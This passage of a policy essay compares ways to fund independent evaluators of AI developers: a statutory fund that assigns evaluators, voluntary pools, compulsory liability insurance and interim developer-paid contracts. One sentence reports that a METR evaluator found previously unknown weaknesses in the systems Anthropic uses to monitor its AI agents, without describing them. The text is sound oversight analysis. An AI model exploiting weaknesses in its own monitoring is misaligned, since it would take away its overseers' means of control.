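Kalkar and colleagues' main proposal, published in November 2026, would stop developers from hiring their own evaluators. A designation body would decide which IVOs are qualified for which kinds of work. A fund administrator inside that body, but with separate governance, would collect the money and hire the evaluators. Neither developers nor IVOs could help to run it. An evaluation would go through these steps:

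1. A law requires companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the expected work. A public body approves the fund's budget and fees, and an independent auditor checks its accounts each year.
2. The administrator divides the money among five accounts: evaluations, the protected reserve, shared methods and new entrants, public reporting, and administration.
3. Qualified IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan, which names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they will need.
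4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts rejects bids that lack the necessary expertise, staff or security. It compares costs only among the remaining bids and takes account of the quality of each IVO's past work.
5. The company can object to the chosen IVO if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. It can't ask for another simply because it would prefer one.
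6. The administrator pays the IVO at each milestone without seeing the findings.
7. The company and the designation body receive the full report. The company can fix problems and have the IVO retest them, or dispute the findings. The public receives a statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits.

This would stop the developer from choosing the evaluator, setting the fee and deciding on renewal, which are three of the payer's main powers. In the incentive condition, p would fall sharply, because a developer that disliked a report couldn't send the next contract elsewhere. The fund wouldn't give the evaluator better access to evidence or stop it from selling advice, so the arbitration authority and the ban on other services would still be necessary.

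The best evidence in its favour is the Gujarat reform, which also combined assignment, central funding and back-checks. But Gujarat assigned auditors by lottery, whereas a committee would choose the evaluators. Its members would probably come from the same professional circles as the evaluators, and they might come to favour reassuring evaluators or alarming ones. The committee could reduce this risk by drawing lots among the bids that pass the technical test. If only one bidder qualified, both methods would select the same evaluator.

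The proposal leaves some room for influence. IVOs would still compete partly on cost, so a bidder could win by planning fewer days of testing. Companies could also give technical advice on the request for proposals, which might help the committee avoid an impossible test but might also steer the evaluation away from an awkward question.

The fund would also have to cover far more than the leading developers. Kalkar and colleagues criticise current laws for concentrating on catastrophic risks and want IVOs to examine products too, such as a school tutor built on another company's model. Brundage and colleagues' January proposals concentrate on leading developers and how much assurance each level of audit can give. The wider plan would find more of the ordinary harm AI does, but it would need many more evaluators and give the public less detail than the reports Charnock and colleagues recommend.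 Chowdhury and her co-authors work for organisations in the evaluation field, which could benefit from a large new fund.

An earlier proposal, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would have been easier to start. It asked developers to pool money voluntarily, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. But a developer that can stop paying keeps some influence. If four companies contribute equally, one that leaves after a harsh report cuts the budget by a quarter. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts, has a similar weakness. Its trust, which began with $130 million, protects board members from direct pressure but depends on Meta to add more money. A law requiring developers to pay would solve this, but Congress or a state would have to pass it first.

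### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers' essay against letting developers hire their own referees proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of certification by IVOs. Developers would need a policy covering harm caused by their models, and an insurer that accepted an overly favorable assessment could later have to pay claims with its own money.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) illustrates the incentive with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it, and while its owner doesn't gain from the neighbours' safety, an insurer that covers most of the street does. In the same way, a company that insured all the leading developers would have a reason to pay for safety research that each of them might leave to the others.

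The insurer has a financial interest in preventing losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose a hidden flaw adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $20 billion, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. Finding and fixing the flaw would save society $100 million a year on average but save the insurer only $5 million. The insurer would rationally refuse to spend $10 million on a test for the flaw, even though the test would be worth far more to everyone else.

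Developers could also shop for insurers as issuers shop for ratings. If three honest insurers estimate a developer's expected claims at $8 million, $10 million and $12 million, the one with the $8 million estimate can offer the lowest price. Insurers know that the lowest estimate may be too low and can charge more to allow for it, but they need past claims to work out how much more, and there are few for the worst AI risks. An insurer also has reasons to exaggerate a risk if that lets it charge more, and no obvious reason to publish what it finds.

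*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, casts doubt on whether insurers can judge these risks today. It concerns companies that use AI, whose insurers often can't see which models the companies run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without making clients safer. Insurers of AI developers would probably face the same lack of information, since developers hold nearly all the evidence.

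Insurers would therefore need evaluators of their own. An evaluator hired by the insurer would have less reason to please the developer and more reason to find problems that could lead to a claim. Brundage told Fortune that pressure for audits could also come from large businesses that buy AI models. Insurance looks more useful as another source of demand for evaluations than as a replacement for them. It would work best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough for an insurer to cover.

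### The case for letting developers pay now

The fund, the arbitration authority and the certification bodies that Kalkar and colleagues describe mostly don't exist, while direct payment lets an evaluator start within weeks. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and California's criteria aren't due until then. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about six more before the Illinois audits begin. The FRONTIER Act could take longer still. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office that would license IVOs.

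Early assessments can be useful even if small. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR took no fee, so the case is better evidence for quick access than for payment. But one person can't assess a whole company, and larger teams need funding.

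Donations are unlikely to be enough. Tech Policy Press calls them unpredictable and too small for a lasting system. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $200 million a year in embedded evaluation, and METR's $17 million from the Audacious Project would cover about a month of that spending. Governments could pay more, but none of the American laws sets aside money to hire evaluators, and public salary limits can make it hard for governments to compete with AI companies for staff.

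Supporters of private evaluation also point to expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the developers' view, says that outside assessors can add specialist knowledge and independent methods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* praises the bill for drawing on private specialists' skills and on competition between them while the government sets the licensing rules. Private firms may well know more than a new government office. Competition is a weaker argument when the developer chooses the evaluator, because Chile's car testers competed by becoming more lenient.

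The need for speed justifies letting developers pay evaluators for a while, but not letting them approve reports or drop an evaluator over unfavorable findings. A developer could already sign a contract for three assessments, pay for them all in advance and give up the right to cancel because of the findings. It could also let someone outside the company choose the evaluator for the second and third. This would cost the developer little more than the present arrangement and would remove much of the pressure on the first report. The last assessment would still need scrutiny because the evaluator would be hoping for another contract.
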